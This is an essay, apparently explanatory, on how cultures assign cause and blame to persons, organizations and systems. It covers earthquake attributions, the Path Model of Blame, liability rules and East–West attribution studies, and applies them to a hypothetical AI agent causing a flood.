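# How Cultures Blame Individuals, Organizations and Systems, and What This Means for AI Accountability

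## What does it mean to blame a person, an organization or a system?

Blame is the judgment that a party is at fault for a harm and deserves criticism or sanction. Psychologists study how people reach that judgment, and philosophers ask when it is fair. Some psychologists compare countries to see whether people faced with the same harm blame different parties. Some people may first blame the person closest to the accident, and others the organization or its leader. These differences matter in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies and people are usually involved in an AI system, often in different countries, and each can blame another when the system causes harm.

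A hypothetical case shows how many parties there can be to blame. A property firm runs its buildings with an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other systems without needing approval for each step. One company built the agent on top of another company's model. The agent proposes switching off a pump to save power. An employee clicks "approve", the pump stops, and a tenant's home floods, causing a $100,000 loss.

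Each party in such a chain has a usual name. A developer is a company that builds an AI system, and here there are two, one for the model and one for the agent. The deployer is the organization that puts the system to work, in this case the property firm. The user is the person who instructs the system, and the human overseer is the person whose job is to watch or approve what it does. The employee who clicked is the overseer, and may or may not also be the user who told the agent to save power. People looking for someone to blame could settle on any of these:

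- the employee who clicked "approve";
- the person who told the agent to save power;
- the manager who decided that one click was enough of a check;
- the property firm as a whole, or its director;
- the company that built the agent;
- the company that built the model underneath it;
- the AI agent itself;
- the maker or installer of the pump, if it should have had an alarm;
- the tenant, if there was a warning and the tenant ignored it;
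- the public authority that writes the safety rules for such equipment.

They could also decide that it was bad luck and blame no one.

### Cause, blame, payment and repair

Someone who calls the property firm "responsible" for the flood could mean that the firm caused it, is to blame for it, must pay the $100,000, or must put things right by drying out the home and changing how it approves the agent's proposals. These four judgments are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same party, though they applied to different parties after a large earthquake in Italy.

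The earthquake of August 2016 killed about 300 people, most of them in the town of Amatrice. In *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, Massazza, Joffe and Brewin (2019) surveyed 127 survivors the following spring. Participants gave each possible cause of the damage two ratings from 0 to 9, one for how much it had caused the damage and one for how much it was to blame.

| | Cause (average) | Blame (average) |
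|---|---|---|
| Nature | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Building firms | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| The State | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| The municipality | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Chance | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| The mafia | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| The community | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| God | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Nature scored two points lower for blame than for cause, while building firms and the State each scored about a point higher. Massazza and colleagues suggest that blame depends on what a party could have known and on its motives, and many people in the area believed that builders and the State had put profit first.

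The survey is weaker evidence than the table makes it look. Participants read a short note on the difference between cause and blame before they answered, so the results show only that people can separate the two when prompted. The sample was also not random, because most residents were living in campers, containers or relatives' homes and no register listed them. Even with the note, participants gave nature an average of 5.5 for blame, level with the building firms. The standard deviation was 4.0, close to the maximum of 4.4 possible with that average, so many survivors must have rated nature near zero and many others near nine. The high ratings suggest that some people will "blame" a thing that could not have known better.

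Criminal courts reached different verdicts over buildings that collapsed in the Amatrice earthquake. A judge in Rieti cleared the town's former mayor and five others over a building in which seven people died, according to ANSA's *All acquitted in quake collapse of building in Amatrice* (2022). An appeal court sentenced the former mayor of neighbouring Accumoli to eight months for manslaughter over a bell tower that fell on a house and killed a family of four, according to LaPresse's *Amatrice earthquake former Accumuli mayor convicted on appeal for bell tower collapse* (2025). Italy's highest court also upheld the conviction of an engineer who had designed a 1970s extension to the Hotel Roma. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Roma hotel collapse in Amatrice, conviction upheld for construction manager*, the court based its reasoning on causation on a comparison with a third block of the hotel,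 which was built in 1988 to earthquake rules and withstood the same shock. Seven people died in the hotel collapse, but the conviction covers only one of them because the time limit for prosecution had run out on the other six. The time limit ended the engineer's criminal liability for those six deaths, but it did not change the engineer's part in them or whatever blame that part deserved.

The duty to rebuild fell on different parties again. The Italian state promised to pay for the vast bulk of the reconstruction and has approved projects worth €22.7 billion, of which it has paid out around €10 billion, according to Reuters' *A decade after earthquake, Italy's Amatrice struggles to rebuild* (2026). No one had to prove first that the state was at fault. Il Sole 24 Ore's *2016 earthquake, Mattarella* (2026) quotes President Sergio Mattarella, who on the tenth anniversary called the rebuilding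 a matter of "collective responsibility", a phrase that covers millions of people who had nothing to do with the damage. Amatrice's current mayor took on the work for a personal reason: Reuters reports that he ran into the ruins that night and vowed to help rebuild the town if his two sons came out alive.

### How people arrive at blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose the Path Model of Blame, a step-by-step account of how people move from noticing a harm to blaming someone for it. They distinguish blame from anger, which can have any target, including the weather, and from judgments of wrongness, which concern acts. Blame concerns an agent and needs grounds. People will accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but they expect reasons from someone who blames a named person. Some philosophers would object to treating blame as a judgment. The Stanford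 Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Hieronymi, who does, with Jay Wallace, who regards blame as primarily an emotion.

The steps of the Path Model run as follows:

1. The observer notices an event that violates a norm, such as a flooded home.
2. The observer looks for an agent, either a person or a group, who caused the event. If there is none, the observer may feel angry or sad, but blame has no target.
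3. The observer judges whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
4. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence lowers blame, and a selfish or vengeful motive raises it.
5. If not, the observer considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event, and then whether the agent had the capacity to prevent it, which means both foreseeing it and having the means to stop it.

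Observers normally consider a person's duty before their capacity because the person's role is often obvious, while it takes more work to learn what that person knew and could do. They also skip a question when they already know the answer. For example, people who hear of a school shooting don't ask whether it was deliberate.

In the flood case, the employee clicked on purpose but did not flood the home on purpose, so blame depends on duty and capacity. Duty depends on whether the employee's job was to examine what the agent proposed or only to keep the queue moving. Capacity depends on whether the screen showed which pump would stop and what it protected. Two observers can agree on every fact here and still disagree about blame, because one thinks that approving something carries a duty to understand it, and the other thinks that the duty lies with whoever designed the approval step. Ideas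 about what people in a given role owe to others plausibly vary between societies, so culture is likely to affect blame through duty, but this is also where the evidence was thinnest. Malle and colleagues noted that most experiments use stories in which the duty of the person being judged is beyond question. The few exceptions they cite suggest that duty matters a good deal, since people assign stronger duties, and more blame, to those higher up in a hierarchy.

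*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the Path Model by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to an unintended harm. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, duty and capacity, then divided the fault in percentages. The model predicted fairly well which party would receive more blame. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally and one had more of the duty and capacity to prevent the harm, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% under random shuffling. The model predicted the amount of blame poorly. Under the model, parties with identical answers should receive similar shares, but their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% under shuffling. Even the 84% may overstate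 the model's accuracy, because participants answered the questions about duty and capacity shortly before dividing the fault and may have wanted to look consistent.

In the Path Model, people normally use information about causes to decide how much blame to assign. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame may also affect judgments about causes, in a loop that depends on people imagining how things could have gone differently. If so, someone who already dislikes the property firm may come to see it as more of a cause of the flood, and when people in two countries name different causes in a survey, their answers may partly reflect differences in blame.

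### Organizations and systems

The Path Model allows the agent to be a group, but blaming a group may not come naturally. Malle agreed in an interview with Aghapour, *Blame Series Bonus*, that the psychology of blame is tuned to individual people, because people can learn it only in that context.

Blaming a group is also ambiguous. In 1970 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four possible meanings, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lays out. The whole group may be held responsible for what a few members did, as when the US Navy cancels shore leave for an entire ship. Every member may share a fault although only one does any harm; Feinberg's example is drunk drivers, most of whom get home safely. Every member may have contributed to the harm, as in a mob. Or the fault may belong to the group itself and not be divisible among its members.

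Philosophers argue most about fault that belongs to the group alone, and a company is the natural candidate for it. Unlike a crowd at a car accident, a company has procedures for making decisions and continues to exist as its members change. Suppose the property firm had no rule for checking what its agent did to safety equipment, and writing such a rule was nobody's job. Someone could blame the firm for this gap without thinking that any employee behaved badly. Psychologists have compared how readily people in different countries see a group as something that acts and causes things in its own right, an idea known as collective agency.

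"The system" is more slippery still, since after the flood it could mean two quite different things.

One meaning of "system" is the set of organizational conditions behind an error. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, contrasted a person approach, which blames the individual most closely linked to the error, with a system approach, which looks at everything that contributed to it. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare, describes Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of the system approach. An organization has several barriers against failure, each barrier has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The employee's click would be an active failure in Reason's terms, an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the process. A vague approval screen, or a savings target set without regard to flood risk, would be a latent weakness that existed long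 before anyone clicked. Reason preferred the system approach on practical grounds, because disciplining one person leaves the holes in place. But blaming individuals is arguably easier and more satisfying than going after institutions, as *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* observes in summarizing Reason's work.

"The system" can also mean the AI system itself, and people do blame machines. According to the review of earlier work in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), most studies find that people blame an AI system more than a simpler machine, such as a vending machine, but less than a human. Critics reply that a machine lacks the moral understanding that would make it a fit target for blame. An investigator who blames "the system" in Reason's sense is led to the managers and designers who set up the work, but a tenant who blames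 "the system" and means the software may excuse those same people.

### Forms of liability

Someone is liable for a harm if the law can make them pay compensation or punish them for it. Under fault liability, the tenant has to prove that a defendant was careless or meant harm. Strict liability removes that burden, so a company may have to pay for a defective product however careful it was. Justice Traynor of California's Supreme Court gave the classic argument for this in a 1944 case on product injuries. He reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the expense among the public as "a cost of doing business", which has little to do with blame. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. If the employee's click was careless, the property firm could owe money for it even if its directors had done nothing wrong.

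Further rules decide how several parties share a loss, and they can change who pays even when the jury's view of who was at fault stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues explain the American rules with a $100,000 loss for which a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a wealthy defendant and 98% on a defendant with much less money. The victim can claim $99,000 under comparative negligence, which deducts only their own 1%, but nothing under contributory negligence. Proportionate liability would have the wealthy defendant pay only $1,000, while joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full $99,000 from that defendant alone.

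The AI agent cannot owe any of this money. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is not a legal person under current tort law, so a court has to trace responsibility to a human being or a company. They expect a deployer and the developer of the underlying model to settle their shares largely by contract. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, Lima and colleagues (2023) found that members of the public saw both users and developers as legally responsible but expected developers to pay higher damages.

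### Measuring culture

Two of the dimensions psychologists use to compare countries come up repeatedly in research on blame. The first is individualism versus collectivism. People in individualist societies tend to see themselves as separate persons who look after themselves and their close family, while people in collectivist societies tend to see themselves as members of groups that protect them and expect loyalty in return. The second is power distance, the degree to which the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal.

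The best-known scores on both come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed questionnaires that IBM gave its staff in dozens of countries around 1970. Employees rated how much they valued various features of a job, such as personal time or training, and said how often people at work were afraid to disagree with their managers. Hofstede built each country's scores from its average answers. Many later researchers instead measure each participant, by asking how far they agree with statements about, for example, relying on themselves or deferring to superiors.

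Hofstede's scores describe countries, and they shouldn't be used to describe a person, even where the average is accurate. Suppose two countries differ in individualism by half a standard deviation, and answers in both follow a bell curve of the same width. If one person is picked at random from each, the one from the more individualist country will be the more individualist of the two in about 64 pairs out of 100. Guessing from nationality would be only somewhat more accurate than tossing a coin.

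Countries also differ in many ways at once. A gap between American and Japanese answers could come from individualism, power distance, wealth, the expectations people have learned from their country's law, or how a translator rendered the word "blame". To attribute the gap to individualism, researchers need to measure individualism in the people whose judgments they are comparing, and check whether more individualist participants within each country also blame differently from less individualist ones.

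## Do people in different countries see different causes behind the same event?

A causal attribution is a person's explanation of what caused an event. Suppose a colleague shouts in a meeting. One observer attributes it to a bad temper, a lasting trait that psychologists call a disposition. Another attributes it to the situation, such as an impossible deadline. American experiments found that people tend to favor dispositional explanations even when they know that the situation left the person little choice. In the classic version, participants read an essay, learn that someone else chose the writer's position, and still conclude that the writer more or less holds it. Psychologists call this tendency the fundamental attribution error or, more neutrally, correspondence bias.

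In 1994 the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared American and Chinese explanations of the same events. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known task, in which students watched animations of a blue fish swimming near a group of other fish. Sometimes the blue fish joined the group, sometimes it swam away, and sometimes the group caught up with it. American students tended to explain its movements by something inside the fish, and Chinese students by something outside it. The difference disappeared when the animations showed a circle and a rectangle instead of fish.

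Morris and Peng also compared newspaper reports of murders. American reporters focused on the murderer's character, such as having "a short fuse", while Chinese-language reporters focused on circumstances, such as isolation from the community. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents disagreed about how much personality and circumstances mattered, and whether different circumstances might have prevented the killings.

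### Groups as actors

Menon, Morris, Chiu and Hong argued in 1999 that everyone has an unspoken theory about what kinds of things act on their own intentions. The theory mostly concerns individuals in North America and groups in East Asia. On this account, American and Chinese observers both look for an actor whose character explains what happened, but they tend to settle on different actors. This differs from the view that East Asians look at the context and therefore go easier on people.

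Their first study used newspapers again, this time on "rogue traders", employees whose unauthorized trades cost their firms huge sums. American papers mentioned the individual trader more, and Japanese papers referred more to the organization. Using real scandals is a strength, but counting mentions is a crude measure because a reporter can name a bank many times without holding it responsible.

The second study gave American and Hong Kong students a story about a badly adjusted worker who caused problems in a team. Readers could fault the worker for shirking or the team for failing to integrate a member. Morris, Menon and Ames report in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* that the Americans were more likely to attribute the problems to the worker's character, and the Hong Kong students to the team's. This fits the theory, but the team is also part of the worker's surroundings, so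 the result also fits the simpler idea that Chinese observers pay attention to whatever surrounds a person.

A third study separated the two ideas by varying whether an individual or a group acted. In one of its stories, a farmer is grazing cattle when something agitates a bull, which charges, knocks the farmer down and escapes. Half the participants read this version, and the rest read the same story about the whole herd. Everyone then rated the same possible causes, which included dispositions, such as the aggressiveness of the bull or herd, and features of the context, such as provocation by the farmer. Americans explained the act by disposition more when a single bull charged, and Chinese participants did so more when the herd charged. Americans gave more weight than Chinese participants to context when the herd charged, so a general Chinese preference for context can't explain the results.

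The finding is about whose character people see as a cause, not how lenient they are. In the flood case from the previous section, an observer who thinks this way might see the employee's click as a product of the job and the flood as typical of a careless firm. That observer would blame the employee less and the firm more. Later research, beginning with *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* by Zemba, Young and Morris, examines whether people then blame the firm's leader as its representative.

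Asking people directly about their beliefs provides some support. Singaporean students were less likely than Americans to agree with statements such as "individuals possess free will", but more likely to agree with parallel statements about organizations. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to report the theories they actually use, and that the research treated quite different kinds of groups as one category. Families may matter most as actors in China, and companies in Japan. Someone who sees a family as an actor may not see a software company as one.

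The main alternative to collective agency as an explanation is a difference in thinking style. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) describes East Asians as "holistic" thinkers who attend to the whole field and find causes there, and Westerners as "analytic" thinkers who focus on the object. Both explanations predict the original results for a lone fish or a lone murderer. But if the cause were a general thinking style, the cultural difference should also appear with rectangles and footballs, where Morris and Peng found none, and it should not reverse when a herd replaces a bull. On this evidence, collective agency is the better explanation, although much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams of a few researchers.

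The theory also predicts that the difference should be largest when people are hurried or distracted, because they then rely more on ready-made assumptions. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, time pressure led Americans to attribute more to the character of a single animal and Chinese participants to attribute more to the character of a herd. In another experiment, American and Hong Kong participants judged a speaker's true opinions differently when a second task distracted them, but not when they could concentrate. If these results hold in general, culture should affect the first reaction to an accident more than the findings of a careful inquiry months later.

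### Seoul and Los Angeles

Most of these experiments used invented stories and recruited students. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, instead recruited people on the streets of Seoul and Los Angeles in the summer of 2016 and paid each about $10. The final sample was 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. An interviewer read out six stories about plainly unjust acts: a man cheats a stranger at a market, beats his wife without provocation, hits a friend who hurt him by accident, steals a stranger's money, spreads a false rumour, or bribes a witness after starting a fight. Participants first rated how bad each act was and how the man's community would see him. They then heard the stories again and rated the causes.

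| Average over six stories, on scales from 1 to 9 | Seoul | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the act was (1 = extremely bad) | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| How the community would see the man (low = bad person) | 2.59 | 2.43 |
| What caused the act (1 = the kind of person he is, 9 = the situation) | 7.06 | 3.40 |
| Who else would have done it (1 = almost no one, 9 = almost anyone) | 7.09 | 4.13 |

The gap between Seoul and Los Angeles on the cause question is about three standard deviations, compared with about two for the height difference between men and women. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person from Seoul would give a more situational answer than a random person from Los Angeles in about 99 pairs out of 100. Psychological differences between two cities are rarely that large, so the questions may not have measured what they were meant to.

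There are several reasons to doubt this result. If the Seoul answers are taken at face value, participants there thought that most men in the same position would beat their wives without provocation, since that story averaged 7.04 on the last question. Their answers also barely changed from one story to the next, although it would be odd if theft, slander and domestic violence all depended equally on circumstances. On the cause question, Seoul's averages for the six stories all fell between 6.85 and 7.24, while those in Los Angeles ranged from 2.48 for the man who beat his wife to 4.06 for the man who hit his friend.

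The spread of answers is suspicious too. In Seoul, the ratings of single stories had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5. If each person's six answers were unrelated, the personal averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.56, and the actual figure was 0.62. The Seoul sample therefore hardly divided into people who favoured situations and people who favoured character. Nearly everyone averaged around 7, which could equally reflect a widely shared view of human behaviour or a shared way of understanding the question. The English wording is confusing because it asks "how much" the act happened because of the kind of person the man is, yet a high number means that the situation caused it. Anyone who followed the sentence and lost track of the labels would have answered backwards.

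Misunderstanding probably can't explain the whole difference, because the last question has no such reversal and still produced a gap of almost three points. A preference for high numbers in Seoul doesn't explain it either, since people there used the bottom of the scale as readily as people in Los Angeles when they judged how bad the acts were. The direction of the difference also agrees with earlier work on Koreans and Americans, so it seems reasonable to believe the direction but not the size, at least until someone repeats the study with different questions. Holbrook and colleagues call for replication and note that people on the streets of two large cities may not represent their countries. They did not register their hypotheses or analysis in advance.

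The first two rows of the table matter more for the study of blame. People in the two cities gave different explanations for what the man did but agreed almost perfectly about how bad it was. Within each city, too, people who gave more weight to the situation did not judge the acts significantly less wrong. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a bad reputation is useful whatever caused the act, because a man whose circumstances led him to steal will probably meet similar circumstances again. These acts were clear-cut, however. Explanations have more room to affect blame in accidents, where people can dispute what someone had a duty to do or could have foreseen.

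### Beyond East Asia and North America

A theory based on Americans and East Asians may reflect any of the many differences between them. *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* (Bender, Spada and colleagues, 2012) instead compared 65 pupils at a school in Tonga, a Polynesian kingdom, with 254 at a school in Germany. The Tongan pupils saw themselves as much more connected to other people, averaging 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.18 for the Germans. The two groups valued independence equally, which suggests that a group can be more collectivist without being less individualist.

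German and Tongan pupils read stories in which someone suffers because another person breaks a norm, such as a friend who arrives almost an hour late. They rated how responsible the norm-breaker, the sufferer and the circumstances were. Germans put more responsibility on the norm-breaker than Tongans did (2.79 against 1.99), while Tongans put more on the sufferer (1.53 against 0.73). In two further stories, a gift breaks either because a boy pushes the person carrying it or because that person stumbles. The Germans tended to focus on the obvious cause in each story, while the Tongans spread responsibility more evenly.

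A third story concerned a storm that ruined a garden party. Bender and colleagues had written it as an example of harm that nobody caused, but many Tongan pupils attributed the storm to God. Ratings for "another's" responsibility were therefore higher in Tonga, and ratings for circumstances were lower. Questionnaires that offer only "the person" or "the situation" will miss actors the researchers didn't consider. Such answers also vary by place, since survivors of the Amatrice earthquake put hardly any blame on God. The Tongan results fit the idea that people who see themselves as part of a group share out responsibility. But the study covered only one school in each country, so it can't separate the effect of seeing oneself as part of a group from other differences between the two towns.

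Intention seems more basic than the choice between blaming a person and blaming a group. In the Path Model of blame, it is one of the first things observers consider. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how much intention matters in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a town in western Ukraine. The 322 participants heard stories about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive for the act, and in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of that person.

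Overall, when an act was deliberate or motivated, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about five times as high. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant among the Himba herders of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. For the poisoned well, which participants rated as the most harmful to its victims, intention mattered a great deal in the two Western samples and little or not at all in three of the others. Virtually every society forgave someone who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who struck a person to reach a bucket and put out a fire, but none excused a man who hit someone because he sincerely believed it was right.

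Barrett and colleagues mention several possible explanations for the variation, though explaining it was not their aim. In the region that includes Yasawa, people consider it improper, in some contexts, to speculate about others' reasons. Some societies hold a whole kin group responsible for what one member does, so that member's state of mind may matter less. Large societies, where strangers settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence, may have developed more elaborate rules about people's reasons for acting.

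The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), doubted that words such as "bad person" or "on purpose" mean nearly the same thing in ten languages. He also suspected that the Yasawans simply thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale whatever the question. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might well explain some or even all of the variation, and that the team had chosen to cover many societies rather than study a few in depth. Sperber's suspicion can't fully explain the Yasawans' answers, because they judged self-defence and necessity more mildly. But his objection about meaning still holds, and the study is stronger evidence that answers about intention vary than that moral judgments do.

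### Contrary findings and replications

Early accounts overstated how much cultures differ in inferring character from behaviour. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a National Academies chapter, reported that the fundamental attribution error "fails to occur" in India, China and Japan, but Krull and colleagues (1999) found the same tendency in both individualist and collectivist cultures. This finding weakens the claim that East Asians ignore character more than it weakens the case for collective agency. Menon and colleagues never argued that Chinese observers lack a theory of persons, only that a theory of collective agency comes to mind more readily.

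In a 2002 experiment, 49 Japanese and 58 American undergraduates read a student's essay on the death penalty, learned that the writer had been assigned a side, and estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 1 to 15. Americans placed the writers of essays for and against the death penalty 7.5 points apart, while Japanese students placed them only 2.3 points apart. Each Japanese average came from roughly 25 people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, ran the task with 7,197 people and found a pooled gap of 6.5 points, much nearer to the original American result. This shows a strong overall tendency to treat an assigned essay as evidence of the writer's opinion, but a pooled average can hide differences between countries, so it does not disprove a cultural difference in degree.

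The newspaper findings are also less consistent than the murder and rogue-trader studies suggest. *News reporting in the West and the East* (Nagaoka, 2004) compared how the *New York Times* and Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun* explained adult crime, youth crime and scandals in the media industry. The American paper attributed adult crime to the offender's character more often, as the theory predicts, but the study found no difference for youth crime or media scandals. A media scandal closely resembles a rogue-trader scandal, with a wayward employee and a negligent employer, so the lack of a difference there is some evidence against the idea that Japanese papers generally look to the organization for the cause.

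People explaining their own misfortunes don't always follow the simple rule that East Asians favour external causes either. *Causal beliefs and behavioural self-evaluation in cardiac rehabilitation*, a recent comparison of heart patients, found that Americans on average rated genes as 55% responsible for their condition and lifestyle as 42%, while Japanese patients rated genes as 29% responsible and lifestyle as 64%. The rule might lead someone to expect Japanese patients to put less weight on genes, but hardly to put more weight on their own habits. People are also much easier to blame for their habits than for their genes.

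The original contrast between Americans and Chinese has held up better in replication. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* included Morris and Peng's adult task, in which people read a crime story and explain the criminal's motives. According to Wang and colleagues, it found differences similar to the original ones. This is probably the best single reason to think the 1994 result was not a fluke. However, the task only covers explanations of one person's crime, so it doesn't test the more distinctive claim about groups.

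Wang and colleagues added an experiment using pictures of the fish. Before the task, participants looked at American icons such as the Capitol, Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, or landscapes. On a scale from 1 to 5, higher scores mean that participants attributed the fish's position more to something inside it.

| | American images | Landscapes | Chinese images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 students in Hong Kong | 3.24 | 3.07 | 2.70 |
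| 272 students in mainland China | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| 258 mainland adults born before 1978 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.89 |

The pictures shifted the students' answers but had no significant effect on the older adults, who grew up before China opened to foreign trade and travel. Wang and colleagues conclude that many young Chinese people now hold two sets of assumptions and switch between them. Alternatively, students may be better at guessing what a psychologist wants, particularly after having to name the country each picture represents. Either way, if eight pictures can shift a country's average, that average is less stable than it appears.

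### Students, translations and rating scales

The same table shows a problem with relying on students. After neutral landscapes, mainland students averaged 3.20 and older adults 2.93, a larger gap within one country than American icons produced among the students. American and Hong Kong undergraduates are young and educated, and many share films, textbooks and a language of instruction, so comparing them could make national differences look smaller than they are. It could also distort those differences less predictably, because university students are a more select group in some countries than in others. Students also don't run inquiries or set damages, which is one reason to study professionals such as commercial arbitrators as well.

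Even careful translation can distort comparisons between countries. Holbrook and colleagues had one person translate their questions into Korean and another translate them back into English. This is the standard safeguard, and it catches outright errors but can miss subtler differences in meaning. Bender and colleagues went further and checked beforehand that the German *Ärger* and the Tongan *'ita* describe much the same kind of anger. Few studies of blame check words like "responsible" or "fault" this carefully. In *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave Chinese participants different translations of the same material and found noticeable differences in the answers, although they judged most of them acceptable. Since the choice of translation affected answers even within one country, a small difference between two countries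 may come only from how the questions were translated.

Another problem is that people use rating scales differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, some avoid the ends of a scale, and some favor them. If one of these habits is more common in one country, that country's average will shift for reasons unrelated to what people there think caused the event. People may also judge by local standards, so that "very responsible" means more responsible than is usual where they live.

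A good design can cancel out much of the effect of these rating habits. In the bull and herd study, a Chinese habit of giving high ratings would have raised Chinese scores for both stories, and a habit of avoiding extremes would have shrunk the difference between them. Neither habit on its own would make one nationality favour character for the bull and the other favour it for the herd. The Seoul and Los Angeles study has no such safeguard on its cause questions, because the high end of the scale always meant "the situation" or "almost anyone". Reversing the labels for half the participants would have shown how much of the gap came from how people used the scale.

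## When an organization causes harm, who inside it gets the blame?

An organization has "no soul to damn; no body to kick", as the legal scholar John Coffee put it, so people who blame an organization may still want a person to answer for the harm. In the flood case, a tenant who decides that the property firm was careless could also blame the employee who clicked "approve", the manager who set up the approval step, or a director who did not know about the pump.

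In several well-known Japanese cases, the person at the top took responsibility for the harm. When a Japan Air Lines jet hit a mountain in 1985 and killed more than 500 people, a major newspaper called the chief executive's resignation unavoidable, and the chief executive resigned before anyone had identified the cause. In 1996 a health minister took a 20% pay cut over blood products that had infected haemophiliacs with HIV, although the harm occurred long before the minister took office. The director of a Tokyo hospital resigned in 2002 over a cover-up that was complete before the director took the job.

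Zemba and colleagues start from these examples but do not rely on them, because the public may have suspected that each leader contributed to the harm. They propose that many East Asian observers first blame the organization as a whole and then, because an organization is hard to punish, extend the blame to whoever currently represents it. This proxy blame falls on leaders because they represent the organization, not because of anything they did. It doesn't fit the Path Model, in which people blame an agent only for causing a harm or failing to prevent it.

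### A principal who arrived too late

Testing this idea requires a leader who could not have caused the harm. In the best-known experiment, 56 students at Stanford University and 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan read about a school cook who forgot to put eggs in the refrigerator. A pupil got food poisoning from the lunch, and the hospital bill was $1,000. In one version, the principal retired after the incident and a new one took over. In the other, the same principal had run the school for five years. Participants rated whether each party was responsible on a scale from 1 ("I don't think so") to 4 ("I think so").

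| Average responsibility when the principal was new | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| School | 2.94 | 3.84 |
| Former principal | 2.32 | 3.13 |
| New principal | 1.29 | 2.16 |

Both groups blamed the cook most. The Americans rated the cook's blame a full point higher than the school's, while the Japanese rated the two almost equally.

The Japanese students also blamed the new principal more than the Americans did, averaging 2.16 to the Americans' 1.29, but a rating of 2 meant only "not much". On whether the new principal should take a pay cut, the Japanese averaged 1.84 and the Americans 1.03. In this experiment, the Japanese students added a modest amount of proxy blame without shifting the blame from the worker to the boss. With about 30 people from each country reading this version, the true difference in blame ratings could plausibly be anywhere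 from 0.4 to 1.3 points.

If the two-step account is right, the Japanese students blamed the new principal more because they blamed the school more. The gap should therefore be smaller between Japanese and American students who blamed the school equally. Zemba and colleagues checked this with a mediation test, which adjusts for how much each student blamed the school. With that adjustment, the statistical link between nationality and blame for the principal fell from 0.45 to 0.25, where 0 means no link. Blame for the school could therefore account for a bit less than half of the difference.

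A second test fits the theory more closely. Blame for the school carried over more strongly to the new principal among students who thought the principal was in a position to represent the school. Whether students thought the principal had any control over the incident made no significant difference.

Neither test can show which judgment came first, because each student rated the school and the principal in the same sitting. The Japanese students also rated every party except the cook as more responsible than the Americans did, so they may have spread responsibility more widely, as the Tongan pupils did in the previous section. To check whether a habit of giving high ratings could explain the results, Zemba and colleagues adjusted each rating for the person's other answers. The differences remained, but this adjustment can't rule out a real inclination to spread responsibility.

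### On duty and off duty

The team's first study had a much better sample, though all the participants lived in Japan. Zemba and colleagues mailed questionnaires to 1,000 randomly chosen residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo. Of the 415 who replied, 325 took part in this experiment. They read about a shipping company's driver who injured someone while speeding, which the company strictly prohibited. The driver was either on the job, helping a friend move house on a holiday, or helping a supervisor move. A new manager took over just after the accident.

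On a scale from 1 to 4, residents rated the company's blame at 3.52 when the driver was working and 1.78 when the driver was helping a friend. They blamed the new manager less, at 2.06 and 1.50 respectively. In this study, blame for the company accounted for nearly all of the effect that the driver being on duty had on blame for the manager.

Residents seem to have blamed the new manager, not just expected the manager to fix the problem. People who rated the new manager as more responsible were also more likely to want a pay cut, a fine or an apology, but they were no more likely to want the manager to improve training and monitoring. However, the story did not specify the new manager's earlier position in the company, so some residents may have assumed that this person already had some influence. The school study avoids this problem because its principal joined after the poisoning.

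### Blame after a merger

Most leaders are not newcomers, so the third study kept the leaders in place and varied the company's boundaries. In its scenario, two factories on a lake each released a harmless waste. Years later, people discovered that the wastes had combined into a poison, which the most advanced science of the time could not have predicted. Depending on the version, the factories belonged to one company, to two separate companies, or to two companies that had since merged. The same two chief executives were in charge throughout.

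The merger should make no difference if people hold executives responsible only for what they could have controlled at the time, but it should make them as blameworthy as the heads of a single company if people hold them responsible for what they represent now. The study had 81 American and 81 Japanese students, with 27 from each country reading each version.

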